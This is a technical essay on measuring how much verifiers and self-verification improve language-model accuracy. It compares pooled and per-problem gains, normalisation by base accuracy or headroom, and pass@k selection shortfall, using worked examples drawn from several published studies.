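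The likelihood ratio also explains when adding a second verifier helps. If two verifiers with L = 2 make independent errors and an answer must satisfy both, L becomes 4. In the running example, half the surviving answers would then be correct, a gain of 30 points. Song and colleagues tested combined filters made by prompting the same model in different ways. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 5.27 points and filtering by marks gained 2.78, while requiring both gained 7.68. But for the 0.5B model, adding a filter that gained only 0.21 points by itself reduced the gain from 3.39 to 3.12.

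However, verifiers often make the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote would accept most such answers every time. Voting lowers precision whenever it increases f by a larger factor than t, which is the same as lowering L. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

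### Pooled and per-problem gains

The formula above treats all the answers as one set. For a benchmark with many problems, the researcher has to decide whether to apply it to all the answers together or to each problem separately.

For each problem, Zhou and colleagues take the generator's 64 answers and compute the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepted. They average these shares over the problems and subtract the generator's average accuracy to get the "verification gain", which is the expected improvement from picking one accepted answer at random for every problem. Song and colleagues' definition works the same way, because they rescale the weights within each problem.

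Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy. This resembles the measure above, but in their appendix they calculate precision from the accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate of a whole dataset, which pools its easy and hard problems. They average over datasets afterwards, so problems from different benchmarks aren't pooled.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, and the generator always solves 500 of them and never solves the other 500. The generator writes one answer to each problem, and the verifier has t = 0.8 and f = 0.4.

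| | Problems it always solves | Problems it never solves | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accepted answers | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Accepted and correct | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Precision | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

Base accuracy is 50%, so the pooled gain is 16.7 points. Now consider a developer who has the generator retry each problem until the verifier accepts an answer. The first 500 problems get a correct answer, as they would have without the verifier. The other 500 still get a wrong answer, because the generator never produces a correct one. Accuracy stays at 50%, so the gain from retrying is zero.

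The 16.7 points come from leaving questions unanswered. The verifier rejects 60% of the answers to the impossible problems but only 20% of those to the easy ones, so the 600 problems that still have an answer are easier on average. A medical service might well prefer 400 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and 400 referrals to a doctor over 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones. But the number of correct answers falls from 500 to 400, and a developer who has to answer every question gains nothing from the verifier.

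Lu and colleagues derive their measure by arguing that, with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to precision, as long as the generator has some chance of producing a correct one. This is true for a single problem but not necessarily for a dataset, even if the generator has some chance of solving each problem. If the success rates in the example were 99% and 1% instead of 100% and 0%, the pooled gain would still be 16.7 points, but resampling would raise accuracy by only 0.7 points.

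The difference between the two averages has a simple form. When every problem has the same number of answers, pooled precision is an average of the per-problem precisions in which each problem counts in proportion to its acceptance rate. It follows that

pooled gain = per-problem gain + Cov(acceptance rate, precision) / mean acceptance rate

where the covariance is taken across problems. If the verifier accepts more answers on the problems where its acceptances are more reliable, the pooled gain is larger than the per-problem gain. This is always so when t and f are the same on every problem, t exceeds f and the problems differ in difficulty, because easier problems then have both a higher acceptance rate and a higher precision.

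The opposite can happen if t and f vary. For example, a verifier might accept half the correct answers and none of the wrong ones on a problem with a base accuracy of 80%, but accept everything on a problem with a base accuracy of 20%. The per-problem gains are 20 points and zero, an average of 10. With 100 answers to each problem, however, the verifier accepts 140 answers, of which 60 are correct. Pooled precision is therefore 42.9%, which is 7.1 points below base accuracy. Lu and colleagues describe verifier gain as a bound on what resampling can achieve, but resampling exceeds that bound in this example.

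That case is probably unusual. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifiers they tested accepted correct answers more often on easy problems, but rejected wrong answers at a rate that had no predictable relationship with difficulty. Acceptance rates and precision should therefore both tend to be higher on easy problems, so the pooled gain should usually overestimate the gain from resampling.

How much the pooled gain overstates the per-problem gain depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar gives figures for 128 problems from MATH, a competition maths benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved them 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of them. If the verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4 judged these answers, the pooled gain would be 15.5 points. If we treat the 44 problems as impossible, the per-problem gain would be at most 11.3 points, at least four points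 lower, and it would reach 11.3 only if the other 84 problems were all equally difficult.

Real verifiers' scores also reflect how difficult the problem is. On SWE-Bench Verified, where AI agents fix bugs in real software, Iyengar found that a verifier's average score for a task's solutions had a correlation of 0.59 with the share that were correct. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79 when all the solutions were pooled but 0.75 within tasks. So part of its apparent skill came from recognising easy tasks, which does not help it choose between solutions to the same task.

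Pooling does have the practical advantage of needing only one answer per problem. A per-problem gain needs enough answers to estimate precision on each problem separately, hence the 64 and 128 samples. But with only one answer each, the benchmark in the table is indistinguishable from one where the generator has an even chance on every problem. Both would produce the same four cells and the same pooled gain, although resampling would gain nothing on the benchmark in the table and 16.7 points on the other.

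Pooled precision is also the right metric for some purposes. For example, a developer who collects all the accepted answers into a training set wants to know what share of that set is correct, and problems with more accepted answers make up more of the set.

### Testing the pooled gain by resampling

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the results of resampling. They used the three smallest models from each of four families and tried all 144 generator–verifier pairs. For each problem, the generator wrote answers until the verifier accepted one or it reached ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, they kept the last. They compared each pair's measured gain, averaged across datasets, with the verifier gain their formula predicted. The correlation became considerably stronger as the limit rose from three attempts to ten, and they concluded that verifier gain reliably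 predicts the gain from resampling.

This experiment can test the pooling objection because every problem gets an answer, so the verifier can't improve accuracy by skipping the hard ones. If the pooled gains came entirely from skipping, the measured gains would all be close to zero, and the formula would have little to predict. A strong correlation therefore suggests that verifiers with a high pooled gain choose better answers.

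But the correlation can be perfect even when the predicted gains are far too large. Suppose a generator has an even chance of solving half the problems in a benchmark, always solves a quarter and never solves a quarter, and each verifier has the same t and f on every problem. Resampling helps only on the problems where the generator has an even chance, so the measured gain with unlimited attempts is half the pooled gain, whichever verifier the developer uses. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the pooled gain is 16.7 points and the measured gain is 8.3. Across many verifiers, the two gains would fall on a straight line with a correlation of 1, but every prediction would be double the measured gain. Detecting this requires checking the slope of the line or the average size of the error.

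The stronger correlation at ten attempts doesn't settle the matter either. On a single problem, the expected gain from up to N attempts is

gain after N attempts = filtering gain × [1 − (1 − a)^(N − 1)]

The exponent is N − 1 because the developer keeps the last answer whether or not the verifier accepts it. At an acceptance rate of 48%, three attempts achieve 73% of the filtering gain and ten achieve 99.7%. A stricter verifier that accepts only 10% of answers achieves 19% with three attempts and 61% with ten. With few attempts, the measured gain depends heavily on how strict each verifier is, which weakens its relationship with the filtering gain. More attempts reduce this problem, but they bring the measured gain closer to the per-problem gain, and the pooled gain may still be higher.

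The experiment is thus decent evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models on a fixed collection of benchmarks, which is how Lu and colleagues mainly use it. It is weaker evidence that a verifier gain of ten points corresponds to a ten-point increase in accuracy. It also provides little evidence about comparisons between benchmarks, because each pair's result is an average over datasets, and some datasets mix easy and hard problems more than others. Their logic puzzles, for example, have two to eight variables and two to eight clauses. Computing pooled and per-problem gains from the same repeated samples, separately for each dataset, would show how much of the pooled gain remains within individual problems.

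### When the verifier rejects every answer

Computing the gain for each problem requires a rule for problems where the verifier accepts no answers, because precision is then zero divided by zero. In Song and colleagues' definition, if no answer reaches a fixed threshold, all the weights are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one. Quantile filtering avoids this because it always keeps the highest-scoring answers.

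When the verifier rejects all 64 answers, Zhou and colleagues use the generator's base accuracy, as if the developer had picked one of the answers at random. In their resampling experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt instead. Both rules leave the developer with a rejected answer, and they give the same expected accuracy on a problem if the attempts are independent and the number of attempts is the same.

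Iyengar counts a problem with no accepted answer as a failure. If the developer draws N answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, the chance of success on a problem is

success after N attempts = precision × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. With enough attempts, this chance approaches 1 and success approaches precision, so the rule makes no difference unless the verifier never accepts anything. With few attempts, the rule can matter a lot. The table treats the running example as a single problem with a base accuracy of 20%.

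| Attempts | Chance that the verifier rejects them all | Gain if the developer keeps a rejected answer | Gain if no accepted answer counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0 | −4.0 points |
| 3 | 14% | 9.7 points | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |

The one-attempt row shows where the difference comes from. In the running example, the verifier rejects 40 correct answers out of 1,000. A developer who submits nothing when every answer is rejected loses the credit those 40 would have earned.

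When the verifier is strict and the generator is good, the rule for handling problems with no accepted answer can determine whether verification appears slightly useful or very harmful. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on a problem, and the verifier accepts a tenth of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Three attempts produce no accepted answer about 75% of the time. If the developer then keeps a rejected answer, accuracy rises by 1.7 points. If the problem counts as a failure, accuracy drops from 90% to about 25%, a loss of 65 points. A verifier that rejects everything has zero gain under the first rule and loses all of the base accuracy under the second.

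Either rule can be right, depending on how the system is used. Keeping a rejected answer makes sense for an exam with no penalty for guessing, while counting the problem as a failure suits a system that submits only approved work. If a blank is better than a wrong answer, as in the medical case, reporting the share of problems answered and the accuracy on those is more informative than combining them into a single gain figure.

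Pooled precision is undefined only if the verifier rejects every answer in the dataset. A problem with no accepted answers does not affect pooled precision, though its answers still count towards base accuracy. Dropping such problems from a per-problem average would have a similar effect, and would again reward the verifier for rejecting every answer to a hard problem.

Two details of Zhou and colleagues' rule could affect a replication. First, their notation defines the fallback as the generator's pass rate over the whole dataset, but their explanation, picking at random from the original answers, implies the pass rate on the problem itself. They surely intend the latter. If the generator solves a problem 2% of the time and averages 50% over the dataset, a verifier scored by the literal notation would gain 48 points on that problem by rejecting every answer. Second, they count an invalid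 verdict, such as one from a verifier that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, as half an acceptance. If a verifier rejects 63 of 64 answers to a problem and gives an invalid verdict on the other, the fallback doesn't apply, and the score for the whole problem depends on whether that one answer is correct.

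## Gains divided by base accuracy or by remaining headroom

The verifier in the running example raises accuracy from 20% to 33.3%. The gain is 13.3 points, but it is also two thirds of the accuracy the generator started with, and one sixth of the 80 points it had left to gain. The last two figures come from dividing the filtering gain by base accuracy or by headroom, which is the share of answers that are wrong, 1 − p. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, both have a short form:

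headroom-normalised gain = filtering gain / (1 − p) = 1 − f/a

base-normalised gain = filtering gain / p = t/a − 1

The headroom-normalised gain is the proportion of the error rate that filtering removes. In the example, the error rate falls from 80% to 66.7%, a reduction of one sixth. The base-normalised gain is the proportional increase in accuracy.

### Two denominators

Song and colleagues divide by headroom partly because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. They add that its few remaining errors are probably subtle, so even a small improvement may take a very strong verifier. Dividing by headroom removes the one-point limit on the score, because a perfect verifier then scores 100% at any base accuracy. It accounts only roughly for how subtle the errors are, because the same gain counts for more when headroom is small, whether or not the remaining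 errors are hard to spot.

Dividing the gain by base accuracy favors weaker generators. A perfect verifier scores 400% when base accuracy is 20%, but only about 1% when it is 99%. A five-point gain becomes 50% for a generator that starts at 10% and 5.6% for one that starts at 90%. Dividing the same gain by headroom gives 5.6% for the first generator and 50% for the second.

Both normalised gains still depend on base accuracy. If p rises while t and f stay the same, the acceptance rate also rises, so the headroom-normalised gain goes up and the base-normalised gain goes down.

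### One Sudoku result, three sizes

Song and colleagues' Sudoku experiment shows how much the measures can differ. They gave models 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a unique solution, and asked them to reason step by step when solving a puzzle and when checking a solution. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is harder to solve than to check, yet only the largest models gained much from checking their own answers. The table lists the three base models that Song and colleagues single out, with the gain divided by base accuracy in the last column.

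| Model | Base accuracy | Gain | Relative gap | Gain ÷ base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 points | 20.81% | 193% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | 5.5 points | 6.87% | 327% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02% | 1.23 points | 1.14% | 61% |

Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.82% to 25.81%. That is a gain of 17 points, a relative gap of 21%, or 193% of base accuracy. Song and colleagues describe the improvement as "around 200%". The choice of measure also affects how models rank. Qwen-2 72B improved most in points and in relative gap, but Llama-3.1 70B improved most as a percentage of base accuracy, because its base accuracy was close to zero.

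Song and colleagues conclude that these models improve more on Sudoku than on maths, citing accuracy improvements of 50% to 300%, but this holds for all three models only when gains are measured as a share of base accuracy. On the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, Qwen-2 72B had a base accuracy of 81.69% and gained 2.51 points from its own yes-or-no verdicts. That is 3% of base accuracy, compared with 193% on Sudoku. But its relative gap was almost the same on both tasks, at 20.16% on GSM8K and 20.81% on Sudoku. For the other two models, the relative gap was much smaller on Sudoku than on GSM8K: 6.87% against 16.68% for Llama-3.1 70B, and 1.14% against 21.82% for Qwen-1.5 72B. Qwen-1.5 72B also gained fewer points on Sudoku, 1.23 against 3.55.

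### An average of ratios or a ratio of averages

A researcher can divide the average gain by the average headroom, or divide each problem's gain by its headroom and then average the ratios. Song and colleagues define the relative gap in the second way.

Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 99% on one problem and from 10% to 19% on another. The average gain is nine points and the average headroom is 50 points, so the ratio of averages is 9/50, or 18%. But filtering removes nine of the ten points of headroom on the first problem (90%) and nine of the 90 points on the second (10%), so the average of the ratios is 50%.

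The ratio of averages gives each problem a weight proportional to its headroom, so hard problems dominate. The average of ratios gives every problem the same weight, and a problem with one wrong answer in 128 counts as much as one with 128 wrong answers. The difference between them is

average of ratios = ratio of averages − Cov(ratio, headroom) / average headroom

where the covariance is taken across problems. When filtering removes a larger share of the errors on easy problems, the covariance is negative and the average of ratios is the larger figure.

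Physics teachers know this problem because they have used the same formula since 1998 to measure how much students learn from a course. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake gives the example of a class whose average test score rises from 44% to 63%. It gains 19 of a possible 56 points, so its "normalized gain" is 34%. Hake calculated this from class averages, but many later researchers calculated it for each student and then averaged the results. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) shows that the two methods agree when all the students start with the same score, but they usually differ otherwise.

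*A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two values are nearly always within 5% of each other in classrooms. There is less reason to expect such close agreement with language models, which often get almost every sample right on one problem and almost every sample wrong on another.

### Large negative values

On any one problem, the relative gap can't exceed 100%, which it reaches when filtering removes every error, but it has no comparable lower limit. If a generator gets 127 of 128 answers right and the verifier keeps only the wrong one, accuracy falls by 127/128 and the headroom is 1/128, so the relative gap is −127, or −12,700%. Song and colleagues' GSM8K test has 1,320 questions, so one question like this would lower the average relative gap by 9.6 percentage points.

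Something similar seems to have happened with Llama-3 70B on Sudoku. Its base accuracy was 1.63% and its gain was −0.84 points, so dividing the average gain by the average headroom gives −0.85%. The published relative gap is −36.12%. For 288 puzzles to average that, their individual ratios must sum to about −104. The model's accuracies on those puzzles sum to only 4.7, so filtering can't reduce them by more than 4.7 in total. For the ratios to reach −104, some of the loss must have come from puzzles with very little headroom. If all 288 puzzles are in the average, Llama-3 70B must have solved at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A single puzzle that fell from 127 correct answers in 128 to about 18% would account for the entire figure.

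The average gain and the average ratio can have opposite signs. When Song and colleagues kept the GSM8K answers that Qwen-1.5 7B had marked 9 or 10, the model gained 0.70 points, but its relative gap was −0.35%. With a threshold of 8, the gain was 1.84 points and the relative gap was 5.50%. A single question falling from 127 correct answers in 128 to about 39% could lower the relative gap from 5.50% to −0.35%, but more than one question must have got worse, because the average gain fell too. On Sudoku, the signs differ for four of the 23 models, but the gains in those cases are all smaller than 0.2 points, so neither sign means much.

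When every sampled answer to a problem is correct, both the gain and the headroom are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Song and colleagues' definition has no rule for this case. Such problems could be excluded, much as *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) discards students who start with a perfect score, or their ratio could be counted as zero. Suppose a generator always solves 40% of the problems and the average ratio on the rest is 10%. The relative gap is 10% if the solved problems are excluded and 6% if they count as zero. Stronger models get every sampled answer right on more problems, so the choice could change the apparent effect of model size.

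Two methods from physics education avoid extreme values. One is to go back to the ratio of averages, since a class's average starting score is rarely close to perfect even if some students' scores are, as *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out. The other is "normalized change", described by Nissen and colleagues, which runs from −1 to +1. It divides an improvement by headroom but a decline by the starting score, so a problem that went from 127 correct answers to none would count as −1 instead of −127.

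### Two formulas in one table

Song and colleagues publish one table of absolute gains and one of relative gaps on GSM8K, each covering 21 base models and eight combinations of verification method and threshold. They don't compare the two tables. Dividing each published gain by the model's headroom gives the published relative gap for some methods but not for others. Here are the results for Qwen-1.5 7B, which has a base accuracy of 53.17% and therefore a headroom of 46.83 points.

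| Verification method | Gain | Gain ÷ headroom | Published relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Correct", 0.7 quantile | 7.18 | 15.33% | 15.34% |
| Probability of "Correct", 0.8 quantile | 7.42 | 15.84% | 15.84% |
| Yes-or-no verdict after reasoning | 4.07 | 8.69% | 14.06% |
| Mark of 8 or more after reasoning | 1.84 | 3.93% | 5.50% |
| Five-round tournament between answers | 3.59 | 7.67% | 10.26% |

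For 17 of the 21 models, all four columns based on the probability of "Correct" match the ratio of averages to within rounding. For the other four, from the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families, the published figures are lower than the ratio by nearly the same proportion in every column. That would happen if the calculation had used a slightly lower base accuracy than the one in the table.

An average of per-problem ratios would rarely equal the ratio of averages, and it is even less likely to do so in 68 table entries. The columns based on the probability of "Correct" are therefore almost certainly ratios of averages, despite the definition. The other columns are presumably averages of ratios. If so, they imply that self-verification usually removed a larger share of errors on questions that a model found easier.

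The inconsistency affects comparisons between verification methods. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" at the 0.7 quantile gained 2.39 points, and filtering by yes-or-no verdicts gained 2.51. The published relative gaps are 13.07% and 20.16%, which makes the second method look far better. Calculating both as a ratio of averages would give 13.1% and 13.7%.

Comparisons between models are safer, provided they stay within one column.

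### Does the gap grow with pre-training compute?

Song and colleagues' best-known finding is that the relative gap grows steadily with pre-training compute under certain verification methods. Their main example of such a method is the score from 1 to 10 given after some reasoning. They suggest that the relative gap may grow linearly with the logarithm of compute. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap.

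The Qwen-1.5 family has the most model sizes. The table uses a threshold of 8, and the columns headed with a division sign are calculated from the published accuracies and gains.

| Size | Base accuracy | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ headroom | Published relative gap | Gain ÷ base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.31% | −0.01 | 0.0% | −0.13% | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.81% | 0.95 | 1.4% | 3.10% | 2.9% |
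| 4B | 50.21% | 2.14 | 4.3% | 6.92% | 4.3% |
| 7B | 53.17% | 1.84 | 3.9% | 5.50% | 3.5% |
| 14B | 63.87% | 1.69 | 4.7% | 8.00% | 2.6% |
| 32B | 70.25% | 1.84 | 6.2% | 8.40% | 2.6% |
| 72B | 74.55% | 2.47 | 9.7% | 14.96% | 3.3% |

The relative gap rises with size under either way of averaging, apart from a dip at 7B. But between 4B and 72B, the gain rises only from 2.14 to 2.47 points, while headroom nearly halves, from 49.8 to 25.5. If the gain had stayed at 2.14 points, dividing it by headroom would have given 8.4% at 72B, nearly twice the 4B figure. Dividing by base accuracy instead gives a fall from 4.3% to 3.3% over the same range. The 72B model's ability to improve its own answers is therefore slightly greater than the 4B model's by raw gain, more than twice as great relative to headroom, and about a fifth smaller relative to base accuracy.

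The trend is not entirely a product of the denominator, because keeping the gain steady gets harder as headroom shrinks. As a rough check, we can treat the whole benchmark as a single problem and calculate the likelihood ratio that would produce each gain. For the 4B model it is about 1.09. With that ratio and the 72B model's base accuracy, the gain would have been only 1.6 points, or 6.2% of headroom. The actual gain of 2.47 points requires a ratio of about 1.14, so the 72B model is probably somewhat better at judging its own answers. Between 4B and 32B, the ratio stays between 1.08 and 1.09, so the relative gap can rise over that range without any improvement in verification. The check ignores differences between problems, which could hide an improvement if the larger models have more questions that they answer correctly every time.

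Song and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the absolute gap on GSM8K did not correlate positively with generation accuracy for any verification method. They took this as further evidence that the relative gap better measures a model's capacity for self-improvement. The result is less surprising given the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks the filtering gain towards zero as accuracy nears 100%. This is a good reason not to read a small absolute gap as poor verification, but it doesn't justify dividing by headroom. The resulting measure rises with accuracy even when t and f are constant, so it will tend to favour stronger models.

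The contrast between the two measures is also weaker than the summary suggests. With the same threshold of 8, the GSM8K tables allow 15 comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family. The relative gap rises in 14 of them, and the absolute gap rises in 11. In the Llama-2 family, the absolute gap rises with model size from 0.25 points to 0.97 and then 3.44. None of those models is more than 50% accurate, so they are still below the range where shrinking headroom limits the gain.

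Sampling temperature controls how varied a model's answers are. When Song and colleagues repeated the Qwen-1.5 experiment at a lower and a higher temperature, the relative gap still rose with compute, except for the 14B model at the higher temperature. They attribute that exception to noise.

Results were mixed for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. The relative gap did not rise consistently with size in the Qwen-1.5 chat models on GSM8K or in the Qwen-2.5 instruction-tuned models on MATH. It did rise in the Llama-2 chat models, but there are only three of those. In the Qwen-1.5 chat models, even base accuracy did not rise steadily with size. Song and colleagues had expected this kind of result, because instruction tuning adds other influences and, in some recent models such as Llama-3.1, already includes a round of self-improvement. That is a fair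 reason to study base models first, but it also means that the trend may not apply to the models people actually use.

Lu and colleagues found that, among 21 post-trained models, those that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They note that this appears to conflict with Song and colleagues' result, and suggest that newer models already check their work as they go, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Searching for phrases such as "let me check", they found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This may well be part of the explanation. But their verifier gain is an absolute measure, and Song and colleagues didn't find a clear trend in the absolute gap either. Testing whether the two studies disagree would require dividing Lu and colleagues' gains by headroom, preferably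 for base models too.

The same question arises with *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models on answers that had passed the models' own checks. Average accuracy on science benchmarks rose by 4.4 points for the 0.6B model and 2.7 points for the 8B model, but the 8B model gained more in maths and coding. Dividing by headroom would reverse the science result if the 8B model's headroom was less than about 61% of the 0.6B model's. These gains were measured after training, so they can include effects other than better selection of answers.

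The finding that very small models gain little or nothing holds for either denominator, since a gain of zero is still zero after division. Song and colleagues report that three models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every method, but their table supports this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, have positive gains in seven of the eight columns, although most of their gains from written reasoning are well under one point. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with one billion parameters did not improve by revising its own work, and that small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. It also cites work in which models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did improve, so the minimum size probably depends on the task and the model family.

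Researchers can also avoid choosing a denominator by giving every model the same baseline. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), two Qwen3 models wrote several short stories for each prompt and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 then judged how often the chosen story beat an unselected one. The expected win rate without selection is 50%, so both models had the same baseline and headroom, and neither normalisation could change their order. The 8B model gained more than the 4B model however many stories they chose from, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

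## Correct answers sampled but not selected

A developer who samples eight answers to a question usually has to submit just one. Picking at random gives the base accuracy, p, while a perfect verifier would pick a correct answer whenever the sample contained one. Real verifiers normally fall between the two. Researchers can report a verifier's gain over random choice, which is much like the filtering gain, or how far it falls below perfect choice, which is the selection shortfall. The same verifier can look useful on the first measure and poor on the second.

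### Pass@k and its two parts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, has a simple form when the samples are independent and answer the same problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the running example is a single problem with p = 0.2, eight samples include a correct answer 83.2% of the time. For a benchmark, the researcher computes pass@k for each problem and then averages the results. Putting the average base accuracy into the formula instead overstates the result. Iyengar shows this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves 27% of MATH problems on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Using the model's actual success rate on each problem gives 61%.

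In best-of-k selection, the verifier scores all k answers and the developer submits the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Researchers can estimate best-of-k accuracy by repeatedly drawing k answers or, as *V-STaR* (2024) does, by averaging over every subset of k answers from a larger fixed set.

Pass@k exceeds base accuracy by the sum of two parts:

pass@k − p = (selected accuracy − p) + (pass@k − selected accuracy)

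The left-hand side is the sampling headroom, the most that selection could add. On the right are the selection gain and the selection shortfall, which is the gap that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure. The recovered share of headroom is

recovered share = selection gain ÷ (pass@k − p)

Sampling headroom is smaller than the previous section's headroom, 1 − p, because it excludes cases where every sample is wrong and no verifier could select a correct answer.

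### Weaver before and after

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, and the college-level and "Pro" versions of MMLU. They compared several methods for choosing one answer, including reward models, which are trained to score answers. The table gives each method's average accuracy, and the other columns are calculated from these averages.

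| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Selection gain | Selection shortfall | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0 | 23.5 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 3.8 | 19.7 | 16% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 4.3 | 19.2 | 18% |
| Average score of ten reward models | 69.1% | 0.7 | 22.8 | 3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 | 4.2 | 82% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 91.9% | 23.5 | 0 | 100% |

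Averaging ten reward models did worse than using the top-ranked one alone. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, averaging did worse than submitting the first answer, so the selection gain was negative. A plain average gives a bad verifier as much influence as a good one. Weaver instead discards the weakest of its 33 verifiers, converts the remaining scores to yes-or-no votes, and weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy. It infers most of the information it needs from how often the verifiers agree, so it requires correctness labels for only about 1% of the questions.

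That inference assumes that verifiers make independent errors, given whether the answer is correct. Iyengar's finding that many wrong MATH-500 answers fool most judges suggests that this assumption is often false. Weaver's results on the four benchmarks are still strong, but they may not generalize. When Iyengar selected the answer with the highest published Weaver score, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86–93%, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On 646 GPQA questions it was only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 rather than 3.3 and the questions were not the Diamond set, so this doesn't contradict the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report on Diamond.

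The Weaver paper's headline figure, a 14.5% average reduction in the gap, is probably in percentage points. It is hard to reconcile with the table as a share of the gap, because Weaver's shortfall there is 79% smaller than majority voting's. According to the paper's conclusion, Weaver closes the gap by 12.8% for 8-billion-parameter models and 16.0% for 70-billion-parameter ones, and these figures match its percentage-point gains over majority voting in one of the paper's tables. With the samples fixed, each point of selected accuracy gained over another method reduces the gap by one point.

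### One AIME result, two headlines

Arihant Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, reports a shortfall for models that select among their own answers. He used 86 problems from the AIME, where every answer is an integer and grading is exact, and drew eight samples per problem. The abstract gives GPT-5.4-mini a pass@8 of 54.7% and a selected accuracy of 41.9%, and says that the model recovered 36% of its sampling headroom. It doesn't give base accuracy, but the three figures determine it:

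(41.9 − p) ÷ (54.7 − p) = 0.36, so p ≈ 34.7%

The sampling headroom is therefore about 20 points, which divides into a selection gain of about 7 and a shortfall of about 13.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct answer to 47 of the 86 problems and selected a correct one for 36. Random choice would have solved about 30, so self-verification added about six problems and missed eleven that had a correct answer available. Jain emphasizes these misses and describes a "self-verification cliff". It is equally accurate to say that self-verification raised accuracy from 34.7% to 41.9%, a relative improvement of about a fifth.

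The data don't show Jain's further claim, that the cliff is a structural ceiling on self-improvement without outside help. A model can still learn from the answers it selects if they are better than its average answer. The generator also accounts for more of the failures than the verifier does, since 39 of the 50 problems that GPT-5.4-mini got wrong had no correct answer to select.

He also concludes that the cliff widens with ability, because the stronger of his two generators had the larger shortfall. But the shortfall is the sampling headroom multiplied by the share that the verifier fails to recover, so it can grow just because there is more headroom. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%. If it was the stronger generator, its shortfall was more than GPT-5.4-mini's 12.8 points, and at that recovery rate its selection gain was more than 9.6 points, compared with about 7 for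 GPT-5.4-mini. Self-verification would then have helped the stronger model more, even though its cliff was wider. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

The differences between outside verifiers and self-selection are also small. A stronger model from the other family raised selected accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems, which chance could easily produce.

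### More samples and lucky guesses

The shortfall and the recovered share both depend on k, even when the generator and verifier stay the same. The table treats the running example as a single problem. The developer picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all the sampled answers if the verifier rejects every one.

| k | Pass@k | Selected accuracy | Selection gain | Selection shortfall | Recovered share |
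|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 36.0% | 26.4% | 6.4 | 9.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 31.5% | 11.5 | 27.6 | 29% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 33.2% | 13.2 | 50.0 | 21% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 66.7 | 17% |

Selected accuracy levels off at the verifier's precision, one third, while pass@k keeps rising towards 100%. The shortfall is seven times as large at k = 100 as at k = 2. As k grows, the recovered share approaches the headroom-normalised gain, here one sixth, because pass@k approaches 100% on any problem the generator can solve at all. Weaver's 82% at k = 100 and GPT-5.4-mini's 36% at k = 8 therefore would not be on the same scale even if the benchmarks were the same.

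Saad-Falcon and colleagues state in a caption that the gap shrinks with Weaver as the number of answers, k, increases. This can be true over only part of the range. At k = 1 there is only one answer to select, so the gap is zero for every verifier and must widen before it can shrink.

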